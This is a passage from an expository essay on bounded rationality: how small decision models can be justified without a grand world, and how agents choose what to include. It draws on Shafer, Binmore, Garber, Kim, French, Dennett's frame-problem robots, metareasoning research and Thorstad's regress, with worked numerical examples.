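Savage, Joyce, and Grant and Quiggin all judge a small model by comparing it with a larger one. Their tests require the larger model to exist, at least as the opinions the person would hold after enough thought, even if nobody could write it down. Several philosophers, economists and statisticians doubt that such a model exists, and have looked for a way to justify small models without it.

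### Preferences made for the occasion

The doubt comes partly from experiments. Since the late 1960s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, and many others after them, have found that people's preferences depend on how the question is asked. Kim's *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality* describes a 1999 experiment by Fischer and colleagues, in which college students compared imaginary jobs that differed only in salary and vacation. Job A paid $31,500 with 15 days of vacation, and job B paid $36,500 with 5 days.

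Most students preferred job B to job A when asked to choose. Later they saw A beside a job C, which had 5 days of vacation and no stated salary, and had to name the salary that would make C exactly as good as A. A student who answered $40,000 implied that A was better than B, because B offered the same 5 days for less money. The majority reversed their preference in this way.

Other researchers have found such reversals in many settings, including real betting. Shafer concluded that "the preferences people express are unstable". Defenders of Savage usually reply that his theory concerns how people should choose, so their actual behaviour is irrelevant. But Shafer argues that Savage's case for the postulates itself relies on factual assumptions that experiments have refuted. Asking people to remove inconsistencies from preferences they already have is different from asking this of people who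 make up many of their preferences when a question arises.

A defender could still say that people should aim to construct a single coherent set of preferences covering everything. Kim replies that nobody can even attempt this, because the complete descriptions involved are too complex for a human mind to grasp. Suppose someone asks you to rank dog whistles by how startling they sound, without letting the ranking run in a circle. If you can't hear the whistles, you have no judgements that the rule could apply to. Restricting the demand to relevant possibilities doesn't help much, since a great many possibilities are relevant to a chess move or weekend plans.

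This argument is hasty, because an unreachable standard can still guide people if they can measure how far they are from it. Nobody can write out π in full, but 3.14159 is a better answer than 3.1, and mathematicians can prove how large the error is in each. People have no such measure of their distance from grand-world coherence, and becoming coherent over more decisions does not always bring them closer to what they want. In Camara's example, the greedy algorithm violated the axioms and earned far more than a coherent rule that treated each decision separately.

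### The analogy with a game of chance

Shafer holds that people construct their small worlds as well as the probabilities and preferences within them. An expected-utility analysis is then an argument by analogy, which compares the person's decision with a gambler's in a pure game of chance. A man who uses the omelette table, for example, is comparing the egg to a wheel with nine-tenths of its rim marked "good". If the comparison is apt, he has a reason to choose as a sensible gambler would.

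Shafer's justification requires only a game of chance, which is a small world that people understand completely. A roulette player knows every slot where the ball can land and how likely each one is. Placing a bet doesn't change the odds, and a chip is worth the same whichever number comes up. An agent can check whether a real decision shares these features. The omelette-maker's comparison with such a game failed when he remembered the guest, because his model didn't include one. The comparison fails for the husband betting on his wife's survival because the value of the prize to him depends on whether she lives.

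On this view expected utility is one kind of argument among several, and sometimes another is more convincing. Shafer had already developed an alternative way to reason about evidence, the theory of belief functions, and he recounts its history in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016). Suppose a neighbour tells the omelette-maker that the egg is rotten, and the neighbour's reports are reliable 80% of the time and otherwise carry no information. A belief function gives "rotten" a support of 0.8 and "good" a support of 0, and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. A Bayesian has to divide that 0.2 between "good" and "rotten", which requires a prior probability that the omelette-maker may have no basis for choosing.

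In *Bayesian Statistics in Scientific Induction* (2025), the statistician Simon French turns Shafer's analogy into a working method. A statistician builds a simplified world and places in it an imaginary scientist whose beliefs are perfectly consistent. Bayes' theorem shows what this imaginary scientist would infer from the data. The real scientists then decide whether to infer the same, using the model "much as a religious parable informs moral thinking". French prefers this to methods that only summarise the data, because those methods leave scientists to interpret the summary unaided, and they may then make familiar mistakes such as ignoring how common something was to begin with.

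The weak point is the judgement that an analogy is good enough, which French accepts nobody can quantify. To quantify it, the scientists would need a second model of how far to trust their judgement of the first, then a third to assess the second, and so on without end. In practice, they check the model against the data, see whether small changes in its assumptions alter the result, and ask whether the conclusion fits what else they know. These checks can expose a bad analogy, but one could still pass them all.

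So Shafer's answer to Laskey's first question is that decision theory has authority in a small world only to the extent that the situation resembles a casino. This is less than Savage wanted, but it gives a bounded agent something definite to look for.

### Worlds that a person can examine in advance

Binmore keeps Savage's theory but limits it to small worlds, which *Making decisions in large worlds* defines as those in which a person can always look before leaping. He calls all other worlds large, and thinks applying the theory to them is like applying Euclid's geometry to the whole Earth. The angles of a triangle drawn in a field add up to 180 degrees, as nearly as anyone can measure, but those of a triangle covering a continent add up to more.

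Binmore makes advance examination a condition because Savage's postulates require only consistency, so a person can satisfy them all and still have wildly inaccurate beliefs. Binmore thinks consistency is worth having because working towards it makes people use everything they know. They imagine each course that events might take, ask what their gut feeling would be after seeing it, and adjust their answers until these are consistent.

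The omelette-maker could do this with an old kitchen test, since stale eggs tend to float in water. Suppose these are his first impressions:

- The egg is 90% likely to be good.
- There is a 20% chance that it would float.
- If it floated, it would be 30% likely to be good.
- If it sank, it would be 95% likely to be good.

The last three imply that the egg is good with probability 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.82, which contradicts the first. If he trusts his judgements about the test more, he can lower 0.9 to 0.82. If he is surer of the 0.9, he could instead lower the probability of floating from 0.2 to about 0.08.

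Suppose he settles on 0.82. His opinions then amount to four probabilities:

| | Good | Rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Floats | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Sinks | 0.76 | 0.04 |

If the egg floats, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.3 that it is good. But the agent decided on 0.3 before filling in the table. The rule only saves the agent from remembering every conclusion reached in advance, which is why Binmore calls it a bookkeeping tool.

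This reverses the usual account, in which a person starts with a prior probability and uses Bayes' rule to work out what to believe later. In Binmore's account, the person first works out what to believe in each eventuality, then summarises the results in a prior. He objects to deriving priors from ignorance, for example by giving equal probabilities to possibilities one has no reason to distinguish. That method assumes the person already has the right list of possibilities, and it would be odd to be sure of that while knowing nothing about how likely any of them is. He does not object to statisticians using priors that have worked well in similar problems.

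In a large world, the person cannot finish the adjustment, and Binmore sees no reason to treat consistency as the overriding aim. Physicists know that quantum theory and relativity contradict each other where they overlap. They would like a single consistent theory, but for now they keep both because each predicts accurately in its own domain. Binmore concludes that scientists must be weighing consistency against accuracy, which Savage's postulates give them no way to do.

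Binmore's restriction means the theory applies to very few decisions. Savage himself thought even a picnic was too large a world, and Binmore accepts that most worlds of interest are too large. It is also hard for an agent to tell whether the world it faces is small. The omelette-maker could reasonably think he had examined everything once he had settled the four probabilities in his table, even if he had forgotten the guest.

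Savage's own condition was looser, since he let people make a world small by limiting what they consider. Under that condition, the theory does apply to the omelette table. But a person needs some reason to trust a table made by ignoring things, and Binmore's account of priors does not provide one.

### One problem at a time

In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), the philosopher Daniel Garber defended applying probability to one problem at a time. A global Bayesian imagines a single set of probabilities for every sentence of an ideal language that could express everything science might ever consider. A local Bayesian uses a language that contains only the hypotheses and evidence relevant to the current problem, and makes a new language for the next one.

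Garber used the local approach to solve a puzzle about evidence that scientists already have. In 1915 Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity explained a slow drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since 1859. Physicists took this as strong support for the theory. But if they were already certain of the drift, its probability was 1, and conditionalising on it could not change the probability of anything else.

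Garber's solution was that the physicists learned a logical fact in 1915, namely that the theory implies the drift. An ideal agent would have known this as soon as someone stated the theory. In a local model, "the theory implies the drift" can be a simple sentence with no internal structure, and a physicist can be unsure whether it is true. Suppose that, before the calculation, a physicist had these probabilities:

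| | Theory implies the drift | Theory does not imply the drift |
|---|---|---|
| Theory true | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Theory false | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The theory starts with a probability of 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. Once the physicist learns that the theory implies the drift, only the first column remains, and its probability rises to 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375.

Garber added a rule to connect such sentences with their meaning. If a person is certain that a theory is true and that it implies some fact, they must also be certain of the fact. He proved that someone can follow this rule and still be uncertain about implications they haven't worked out. So a small language can represent a kind of uncertainty that Savage's theory excludes, which gives the local model an advantage over the global one beyond being easier to use.

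The rule is weak, however, because it allows someone to be certain that a theory implies a second claim, and that the second implies a third, while doubting that the theory implies the third. Garber could add a rule against this, but each added rule requires the person to notice more logical consequences, and enough of them would require logical omniscience again. The local approach also doesn't specify what to carry over from one problem to the next. A physicist could give the theory a probability of 0.375 in one model and 0.1 in another without either model containing an error.

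Greco (2023), in *Idealization in epistemology*, takes a similar attitude to the whole theory of knowledge and rational belief. Philosophers have long studied these subjects with simplified models, and he argues that such models are probably the best they can do. Roussos (2024), in *Daniel Greco's Idealization in Epistemology*, describes this as treating epistemology as inherently idealised. On this view, a probability model is useful for some questions and unsuitable for others, and the useful models need not all derive from one master model.

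Physics has plenty of models like this, but a small model is harder to correct without a master model. An engineer who ignores friction can measure it later and correct the calculation, because a fuller theory describes what friction does. If there is no fuller model of what a person believes, the person can judge a small model only by how well decisions based on it turn out, or by comparing it with other small models, which may lead to different decisions.

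### Coherence relative to a goal

Kim gives a more definite account of what a small model has to contain. The goal a person adopts for a decision determines which consequences are relevant and how to rank them. Kim imagines an undertrained marathon runner who cares about finishing and about staying healthy. These two values don't settle whether it is better to finish in pain or drop out unhurt. The runner then adopts the goal of finishing as long as there is no lasting damage. Given this goal, finishing in temporary pain is better than dropping out unhurt, which is better than finishing with a permanent injury.

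In Kim's minimal sense, a person is rational in a decision if their preferences are coherent and fit the goal they have adopted. They may neglect everything else, which is outside the model.

This seems far too lenient. Suppose Steve can choose between two bets with the same expected winnings, one of which also guarantees him a flogging. If his goal is only to make money, he can be indifferent between them and still count as rational. Kim replies that Steve's mistake lies in a different decision, his choice of goal. He would do better by his own standards if he aimed to make money and avoid pain, and thinking of this would have taken him almost no effort.

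Kim therefore judges rationality at several levels. People can be consistent within one decision, sensible in choosing its goal, and consistent in how they choose goals across many decisions. The students who reversed their preferences may have been thinking about savings when they chose a job and about travel when they named a salary. Each answer could be reasonable for its goal, but together they don't form a coherent strategy for judging job offers.

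If every choice of goal needed a justification from a higher level, the process would never end. Kim doubts that rationality requires people to keep seeking higher-level justifications. But someone who must stop somewhere can adopt a goal that justifies itself. For example, Steve asks what goal a good son would adopt and answers that a good son would aim to be a good son.

The reply about the flogging weakens the claim that a small model can be justified without a larger one. Steve can see that his goal is too narrow only by thinking about pain, which his first model left out. The criticism therefore depends on a larger model, though one that adds only a single consideration. This suggests a position between Joyce's and Kim's. A small model must be justifiable in light of any larger one that the person could build with reasonable effort, but there may be no largest model.

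### Two models of one Saturday

Local views are hardest to defend when two small models assign different probabilities to the same event. Suppose a farmer uses one model to plan her harvest and another to run a visitors' day, both on the same Saturday. The harvest model gives rain a probability of 0.6, and the visitor model gives it 0.4. She values money equally in either case.

Using the harvest model, she pays $60 for a policy that pays her $100 if it rains. Using the visitor model, she accepts $40 from a coach company and promises to pay it $100 if it rains.

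| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Policy bought under the harvest model | +$40 | −$60 |
| Promise sold under the visitor model | −$60 | +$40 |
| Total | −$20 | −$20 |

The farmer loses $20 whatever the weather. This is a Dutch book like the one against the omelette-maker, except that he could see both of his prices in one table. Each of the farmer's models is coherent, so checking either one by itself won't reveal the problem. She can lose this way without a cunning bookmaker, because the insurer and the coach company need not know about each other.

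Kim would call someone who behaves like this a flip-flopper. He notes that preference reversals disappear when experimenters repeatedly exploit them for money, and suggests that the losses force people to adopt a consistent strategy. But he is not sure it is always reasonable to demand consistency across decisions, and thinks it may depend on how the decisions are related. The farmer's two decisions are very closely related, since they concern the same rain and the same bank account. Kim's account explains less about how she should resolve the conflict. Her goals are compatible but her forecasts conflict, and Kim works out how goals shape desires while leaving aside how people form beliefs.

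Binmore's comparison with physics gives the farmer a partial defence. Suppose a neighbour's probabilities are consistent with one another, but he gives rain a probability of 0.9 on days like this, when it rains on only half of them. Nobody can trap him into a certain loss. But he will pay up to $90 for policies worth $50 on average, so he can lose an average of $40 on each, twice what the farmer loses on her pair. If she could improve only one thing, better forecasts might help her more than consistent ones.

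This defence doesn't excuse the loss of $20, which she could avoid without knowing more about the weather. Physicists can keep two conflicting theories because they seldom need both for the same prediction. When they do need both, they treat the conflict as a problem to solve.

The farmer can protect herself from a certain loss by using a single model to price all her bets on rain. De Finetti proved that bets priced from one set of probabilities cannot together guarantee a loss. The model doesn't have to be accurate or cover anything except the events she bets on.

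Two models can be combined into a larger one if they agree on the probabilities of the events they share and the other details of one do not logically restrict those of the other. The larger model keeps the agreed probabilities and treats the remaining details of the two models as independent, given the shared events.

With three models, agreement between each pair of models is no longer enough. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl are each 50% likely to come to breakfast, and the omelette-maker has heard that they all dislike one another. He makes a separate model for each pair of guests, and each model gives a probability of 0.9 that exactly one of the two will come. Any two of these models have one guest in common, and both give that guest a 50% chance of coming.

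He is therefore willing to pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if exactly one of Ann and Ben comes, and the same for each of the other two pairs. The three tickets cost him $2.70. But each guest either comes or stays away, so at least two of the three do the same thing, and the ticket for that pair pays nothing. He collects at most $2, so he loses at least 70 cents.

A bounded agent therefore can't make its small models safe by comparing them two at a time. Comparing all of them at once may be too much work, since checking a list of probabilities for coherence is NP-hard in general. It can reasonably look only for conflicts that are likely to cause large losses, starting with models it uses to make large commitments about the same events. Even this requires a record of its commitments across models.

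### Several small worlds side by side

French has studied how to use several small worlds deliberately. In *Axiomatizing the Bayesian Paradigm in Parallel Small Worlds*, he considers decisions in which experts disagree so deeply about some probabilities that almost any strategy could be the best according to somebody. Analysts can create a set of scenarios by fixing each disputed matter at an interesting value, then carry out an ordinary Bayesian analysis within each scenario. For example, the case for relying heavily on nuclear and renewable power depends on whether and when engineers will develop large-scale energy storage. One scenario might assume that storage arrives early, another late, and another never.

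Savage's theory needs an addition before anyone can compare results from separate small worlds. He considered a single small world, or a series in which each world contained the one before, and his postulates give each world its own source of random events for measuring probabilities and utilities. Nothing guarantees that the scales of separate worlds match. French solves this by using one reference experiment for all of them, such as a wheel that the person considers fair. In every scenario, a probability of 0.6 then means that the event is as likely as the wheel stopping in a section that covers 60% of its rim.

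A common scale doesn't remove disagreements, but it can show which plans are good or bad regardless of them. The farmer could treat her two forecasts as scenarios and evaluate the policy and the promise in each:

| | Policy | Promise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain has a probability of 0.6 | $0 | −$20 | −$20 |
| Rain has a probability of 0.4 | −$20 | $0 | −$20 |

The combination loses in both scenarios, so she can avoid the certain loss without deciding which forecast is right. But she has to evaluate the two deals as one plan. If she evaluates each deal only with the model she made for it, each will come out at zero and she will accept both. The London students made the same mistake when they treated two choices separately, and making more models does not prevent it.

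The scenarios also do not settle many ordinary choices. If the policy costs $50, it has an expected gain of $10 in one scenario and an expected loss of $10 in the other. French's method assigns no probabilities to the scenarios and leaves the people involved to discuss such conflicts. French warns that judgements within a scenario can be harder to make than those in Savage's small worlds. Savage assumed that one of the states in his model was the true one, but analysts may include a scenario that nobody expects, such as one in which every country agrees to drastic cuts in carbon emissions. People then have to say what they would believe and want in a world they will probably never observe.

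The farmer could trade only when the price is acceptable under both forecasts. She would then pay no more than $40 for a policy and ask at least $60 for a promise. This protects her from a guaranteed loss, but she would turn down every price in between, including some good ones. Alternatively, she could give each forecast a weight of one half, which makes the probability of rain 0.5, and buy at $50 or less and sell at $50 or more. The weights combine her two small worlds into a larger one, but it is still far from a grand world because it contains only two opinions about Saturday's weather.

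## Choosing what to put in the model

The farmer already had two forecasts for Saturday and only needed to combine them. Laskey's second question, what guides the choice of a small world, arises at an earlier stage, when an agent has a decision to make and thousands of facts it could consider, but no model yet. Savage left this choice to judgement and experience. Later researchers have tried to do better by treating the choice of model as itself a decision, with advantages and disadvantages that an agent can estimate.

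### Three robots and a bomb

The frame problem is how an agent can find what is relevant without checking everything. Greco illustrates it with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knew that the bomb was on the wagon too, but had not worked out that moving the wagon would bring the bomb along.

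The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. R1D1 has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. Their third robot, R2D1, sorts implications by relevance so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, adding to a list of thousands of implications to ignore, until the bomb explodes.

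R2D1 fails because examining a fact takes time, even if only to dismiss it. A successful agent must leave out most facts without considering them. The omelette-maker, for example, never thinks about the colour of his kitchen walls, so he doesn't have to decide that it is irrelevant to the egg.

Greco uses Dennett's robot story to argue against Harman's view that people reason with all-or-nothing beliefs. The robots have only such beliefs. R1 has no doubt that the bomb is on the wagon, and its plan still fails. So anyone who holds Harman's view also has to suppose that some process picks out a manageable set of questions for people to consider. Greco argues that such a process could just as well pick out questions about probabilities and expected utilities.

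This supports Greco's division of decision-making into two stages, first choosing a small world and then analysing it with probabilities. An agent that meets something its model cannot represent goes back to the first stage and builds another model. He thinks being open-minded means being ready to rebuild the model, rather than giving every conceivable possibility some probability.

The argument shows that both kinds of reasoner need a first stage, but it doesn't show that the same one would work for both. Storing yes-or-no beliefs about ten propositions takes ten items, while storing a full set of probabilities for them can take 1,023 numbers. A reasoner who uses probabilities may therefore need a smaller world, or one with simpler connections between propositions.

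Greco says that nobody yet understands how the first stage works, and he isn't sure what its inputs are. He suggests that researchers study which cues lead people to include or exclude a possibility, and what prompts them to reconsider.

### What one more variable is worth

Decision analysts have a partial answer, which is to treat each addition to a model as an investment. Thinking about a further variable pays only if it might change the choice, so its net value is:

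(chance that it changes the choice × average gain when it does) − cost of thinking

In the original omelette table, the bowl is worth 9.0 and the saucer 8.8. Suppose the man has learned from experience that on one morning in five, a minute's thought reminds him of something that would make a ruined omelette much worse, such as his employer coming to breakfast. On those mornings, the value of having no omelette falls from 0 to −7, and the bowl is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−7) = 8.3. He would then switch to the saucer and gain 0.5.

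The minute's thought has an expected benefit of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If he loses 0.05 by taking the time, he should think. If he loses 0.2, perhaps because the pan is already smoking, he should break the egg into the bowl and accept the risk. To decide, he needs only a rough idea of how often such thoughts turn up something that matters, not advance knowledge of what he will remember.

Thinking is most valuable when the options are close. If reminders came on two mornings in seven, the bowl and the saucer would be equally good before he thought about it, and a minute's thought would be worth about 0.14. If they came more often, he should use the saucer as a precaution, and thinking would help only if it led him to use the bowl instead. If spending that minute lowers his utility by 0.2, thinking is never worthwhile for this choice, however often the reminders come. Information has value in this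 calculation only if it would change what he does with the egg, so news of a war might have none even if it matters far more to him than breakfast.

Poh and Horvitz (2013; first published 1993), in *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement*, worked out this idea for several kinds of improvement. In their example, a host can hold a party outdoors or indoors. An outdoor party is worth 1 in sunshine and 0 in rain, and an indoor party is worth 0.57 in sunshine and 0.67 in rain. If the chance of rain is 40%, the indoor party has a slightly higher expected value, 0.61 compared with 0.60.

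The host could assess the chance of rain more carefully, and expects the new estimate to fall between 0.3 and 0.5, with every value equally likely. Outdoors is better if the chance of rain is below about 0.39, so there is a 45% chance that the extra work will change the location. When it does, the average gain is 0.05.

The host could also distinguish a downpour from drizzle and reconsider how good each location would be in each. Drizzle is slightly less bad for an outdoor party, which puts outdoors ahead by 0.62 to 0.61 before any further thought. Or the host could think of a new option, such as the porch. On Poh and Horvitz's assumptions, the three improvements compare as follows:

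| Improvement | Chance that it changes the location | Average gain when it does | Value before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the chance of rain more carefully | 0.45 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Distinguish a downpour from drizzle | 0.17 | 0.005 | 0.0008 |
| Consider the porch | 0.39 | 0.015 | 0.006 |

The printed paper gives 0.3008 for the second improvement, which must be an error, because on the paper's assumptions neither location could be worth more than 0.63. With the corrected figure, the finer description of rain is almost worthless for this decision, although a careful modeller might add that kind of detail first.

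Poh and Horvitz also consider adding a variable that bears on the weather, such as wind speed. No such variable can be worth more than knowing the weather for certain. A host who knew the weather would hold the party outdoors in sunshine and indoors in rain, for an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.67 = 0.868. This is 0.258 more than the 0.61 available without that knowledge. A host who would have to give up more than 0.258 to model the wind can therefore leave it out without working out how much it would help predict the weather.

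Poh and Horvitz propose a greedy procedure for building a whole model. At each step, the modeller estimates the net value of every available improvement, makes the best one, and stops when none has positive net value. The estimates depend on knowing how such improvements usually turn out. They suspect that experienced analysts have this knowledge, and suggest that automated systems could collect statistics on it. An agent facing an unfamiliar kind of problem has no such record on which to base its estimates.

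The procedure also needs a list of candidates to start from. An agent that calculated the net value of every fact it knew would be in R2D1's position, still calculating when the bomb went off. The formula helps rank a dozen possible additions to a model, but the agent needs some other way to find them.

### Metareasoning and its price

The same reasoning applies to any step of thought, whether or not it adds a variable. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to 1968, when James Matheson applied the theory of the value of information to computation and I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control the search for chess moves. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it into a general theory of metareasoning in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

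In this theory, an agent can always either carry out a computation, which uses resources and changes its estimates, or stop and take the action that currently looks best. *Learning to select computations* (2017) follows Russell and Wefald in defining the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the final decision if the agent performs that computation and continues in the best possible way, minus the value of the resources used by all the computations involved.

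The phrase "continues in the best possible way" makes the definition hard to apply, because the value of one computation then depends on all the computations that might follow it. Russell and Wefald therefore used a simpler rule, which evaluates each computation as if it were the last. Their 1989 paper, *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, reports that this assumption is untenable in general. Yet their program for the board game Othello soundly beat a standard search method while examining significantly fewer positions, though both evaluated positions the same way.

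Hay and colleagues explain what goes wrong with the one-step rule. In an example adapted from theirs, a program must choose between two moves in a game. Move A wins half the time. Move B wins either one-third or two-thirds of the time, and the program considers these equally likely. It can simulate a game that starts with move B, but each simulation reduces its utility by 0.005.

If the first simulated game is a loss, the probability that B is the better move falls to 1/3, and B's overall chance of winning falls to 4/9. A win in the next simulation would only raise that chance back to 1/2, the same as A's. Under the one-step rule, another simulation therefore has no value, so the program stops and plays A.

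Two wins in a row, however, would raise B's chance to 5/9, which is 1/18 better than A. The probability of two wins is 4/9 × 1/2 = 2/9, so simulating again, and once more after a win, has an expected gain of 2/9 × 1/18, or about 0.012. Running these simulations reduces the payoff by only about 0.007 on average, so the program should keep simulating.

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the rule recommends another computation, so does the ideal policy, so the rule can only err by stopping too early. They also prove that the ideal policy's average number of computations cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. Knowing whether the egg was good would be worth 0.8 to the omelette-maker, since he would use the bowl for a good egg and throw a rotten one away. If each thought about the egg costs 0.05, he should have at most 16 of them on average.

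In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015) studied how hard it is to find the ideal policy when time passes while the agent plans, as it does for a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. They proved that the time needed to solve this metareasoning problem grows at most as a fixed power of the time needed to run the agent's planning program to completion. That result is encouraging by the usual standards of computer science, but they conclude that exact metareasoning is "utterly impractical".

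One reason is that it takes noticeably longer than solving the original problem, so the rover would have to decide how to divide its time between planning and thinking about planning. The method in their proof also starts by running the planning program to the end and recording every step. By then the rover has its plan and no longer needs to know how long to spend planning. Finally, the proof assumes that the rover knows in advance how its planning program will progress, but real agents can predict this only roughly at best.

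Lin and colleagues resort to the one-step assumption and repeat the calculation at every moment, so a rover that stops thinking can start again later. The method worked well in simulations where there was much to gain from metareasoning.

In *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning*, Godara and Alemán (2024) consider a player who chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown odds. Before each play, the player can look ahead by adding branches to a tree of possible wins and losses. The exact metareasoning problem has to cover every partial tree the player might have built so far, and the number of these partial trees grows exponentially with the number of branches.

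They prove that an ideal player thinks before a play only if the thinking will change which machine the player chooses next. Thoughts that would be useful only after a particular run of wins and losses can wait, because most such runs never happen. For this kind of problem, the theorem supports Savage's second proverb, about crossing bridges when one comes to them.

The result depends on an ideal that no real player meets. In this model, looking ahead along a given branch always has the same outcome, so the ideal policy already accounts for whether the player will change their mind. The omelette-maker cannot know in advance whether he will change his. His minute's thought changes nothing four times out of five, but it is still worth having after deducting 0.05 for it.

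### Deciding how to decide

*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that Russell and Wefald themselves recognised that exact metareasoning places a great burden on the metareasoner, and that controlling this burden would require another reasoner above it. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the resulting regress with an example about retirement savings.

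Suppose someone has to choose how much to save this year. Thinking about it takes effort, so they also have to choose how to decide, such as by copying a colleague or building a spreadsheet. That choice takes effort too, so they have to choose how to make it, and so on. It's unclear which of these problems the person really faces. If a rational choice at each level requires a rational choice at the level above, it's also unclear whether anyone can ever choose rationally.

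Many theorists of bounded rationality, including Simon, count an action as rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Some have applied this view to the regress by extending the series of problems to infinity and looking for a solution at the limit. Thorstad objects that infinite hierarchies have little to do with the situation of bounded agents, and that judging actions by the deliberation behind them hides mistakes.

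Thorstad illustrates the second point with a puzzle. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, because they read "$1.00 more than" as "$1.00", but it costs 5 cents. It may be sensible not to check every sum that looks easy, since checking takes effort and most such sums are easy. But 10 cents is still the wrong answer, and Thorstad wants to be able to say that someone who bet on it bet irrationally.

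Another response is to lower the standard, so that a satisfactory choice counts as rational even if a better one was available. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed ending the regress this way, by stopping deliberation at some level and settling for something good enough. Thorstad replies that a seller who could get more for their house, with no delay or risk, has no good reason to refuse the extra money. The agent must also decide how good is enough, which can itself require further deliberation.

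His own proposal, which he calls level separation, is to judge each level directly and by the same demanding standard. An action is rational if no available action has a higher expected utility, and a way of deciding is rational if no available way of deciding does better after subtracting the utility lost by using it. The two verdicts can differ. Suppose the omelette-maker was told that his employer is coming but has forgotten, and thinking for a minute would reduce his utility by 0.2. He is right not to stop and think, but given what he knows, he is still wrong to use the bowl.

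On this view, people face a problem only if they have options they can act on, which for most people means the first few levels of the regress. Each of these problems has its own answer, even if nobody has solved the one above it. A choice can therefore be rational despite the regress, and a small world can be a good choice even when it leads to a bad recommendation.

Even with a standard for when a choice of model is rational, an agent still needs a way to make the choice. Thorstad suggests that people regulate their thinking largely by feelings, such as a sense that an answer isn't quite right, rather than by reasoning about their reasoning. In experiments with puzzles like the bat and ball, people take longer and feel less sure of their answers than they do on versions without the tempting wrong answer. Consulting such a feeling takes almost no effort, so it needs no further deliberation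 to justify it, but the feeling is only as reliable as the experience that shaped it.

### Choosing what to attend to

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, offer a version of decision theory for thinkers who are not logically omniscient, in which one mind holds several sets of probabilities. In their example, Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds, and Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note nearby. Watson should obviously look at the note. But a theory that makes him certain of every logical truth implies that he already knows the answer and would gain nothing by looking.

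Elga and Rayo point out that someone with a single set of probabilities can't respect all the obvious logical implications without also respecting some that aren't obvious. Respecting an implication means finding the implied statement at least as probable as the one that implies it. A long proof may consist entirely of obvious steps, and someone whose probabilities respect every step must find the conclusion at least as probable as the premise, however surprising the conclusion is.

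They therefore represent a person by a table that lists, for each kind of circumstance, the probabilities the person can bring to mind in it. Two people who both know how to spell "dreamt" may try to think of a six-letter English word ending in "mt". One answers at once and the other is stuck, although the second would say without hesitation that "dreamt" is such a word if asked. In each circumstance, a person should maximise expected utility using the probabilities available there.

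People respect an obvious step in reasoning when they are attending to the statements involved, and what they notice remains available to them afterwards. For example, Moriarty's associate offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence about the weather is true. When Watson works through the sentence's three parts, he finds that they amount to "it is sunny", "it is not both sunny and windy", and "it is windy". These can't all be true, so the bet is certain to lose.

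Watson can accept the bet, refuse it, or think about part of the sentence, and Elga and Rayo evaluate all three options in the same way. Suppose he initially gives the sentence a probability of 0.3 and expects analysis to settle whether it is true. Accepting at once is worth 0.3 × £100 − £5 = £25 to him. If he analyses the sentence first, he will pay for the bet only if it is a winner, which is worth 0.3 × £95 = £28.50. He should therefore do the analysis if avoiding the effort is worth less than £3.50 to him. Halfway through, examining a new part of the sentence is likely to be worth more than going back over an old one or thinking about something unrelated.

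This way, Watson chooses what to consider by the same rule he uses for every other choice, and he never needs one complete model of everything he knows. But the calculation uses the probabilities he has before he does the analysis. If he were 99.9% sure that the sentence was true, he would value the analysis at half a penny, skip it, and lose £5. By the same rule, an agent will stop looking if there is probably nothing more to find according to its current model.

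Elga and Rayo acknowledge the threat of a regress. In their account, a theorist rather than Watson does these calculations, assigning him the probabilities and checking from outside whether he attended to what he should have. They have to take this view because Watson could not calculate the value of attending to a thought without already having it in mind. Like Thorstad, they offer a standard for judging the choice but leave open how an agent meets it.

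### How people simplify

People constantly choose small models, and some researchers have asked how well they do it. In *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, Icard and Goodman (2015) calculated what a reasoner loses by leaving causes out, though they ran no experiments of their own. In one example, Mary is wearing cycling gloves and somebody wants to know whether she has her bicycle with her. She may be wearing the gloves because she is going cycling or because she has lost her usual pair.

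If both explanations are equally likely beforehand and either would certainly lead her to wear the gloves, the probability that she has the bicycle is 0.67. A reasoner who forgets about lost gloves will put it at 0.96. This error is serious if the reasoner needs an accurate probability, but it doesn't change the guess if the reasoner only has to choose the more likely of yes and no.

Icard and Goodman considered a reasoner who guesses at random in proportion to the probabilities, as some psychological theories suppose that people do. This reasoner is right 56% of the time with the full model and 66% of the time with the smaller one, because the smaller model's exaggerated probability leads to more "yes" guesses. Over more than seven million combinations of numbers, leaving out the second cause lowered this reasoner's score by an average of 0.024, where a correct guess scores 1. So the cause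 is worth including only if thinking about it takes very little effort. A reasoner who always chose the likelier answer would get no benefit from the exaggeration, so the result depends partly on how this one guesses.

Icard and Goodman also considered a model that could include any number of past days. Today's air pressure depends on yesterday's, which depends on the day before, so every past day's weather is in principle evidence about today. They penalized the model by 0.02 bits of information for each day included, a figure they admit is arbitrary. The best model never went back more than three days, whether the weather changed quickly or slowly. In this case, a reasoner can safely ignore everything earlier because each day adds less than the one after it.

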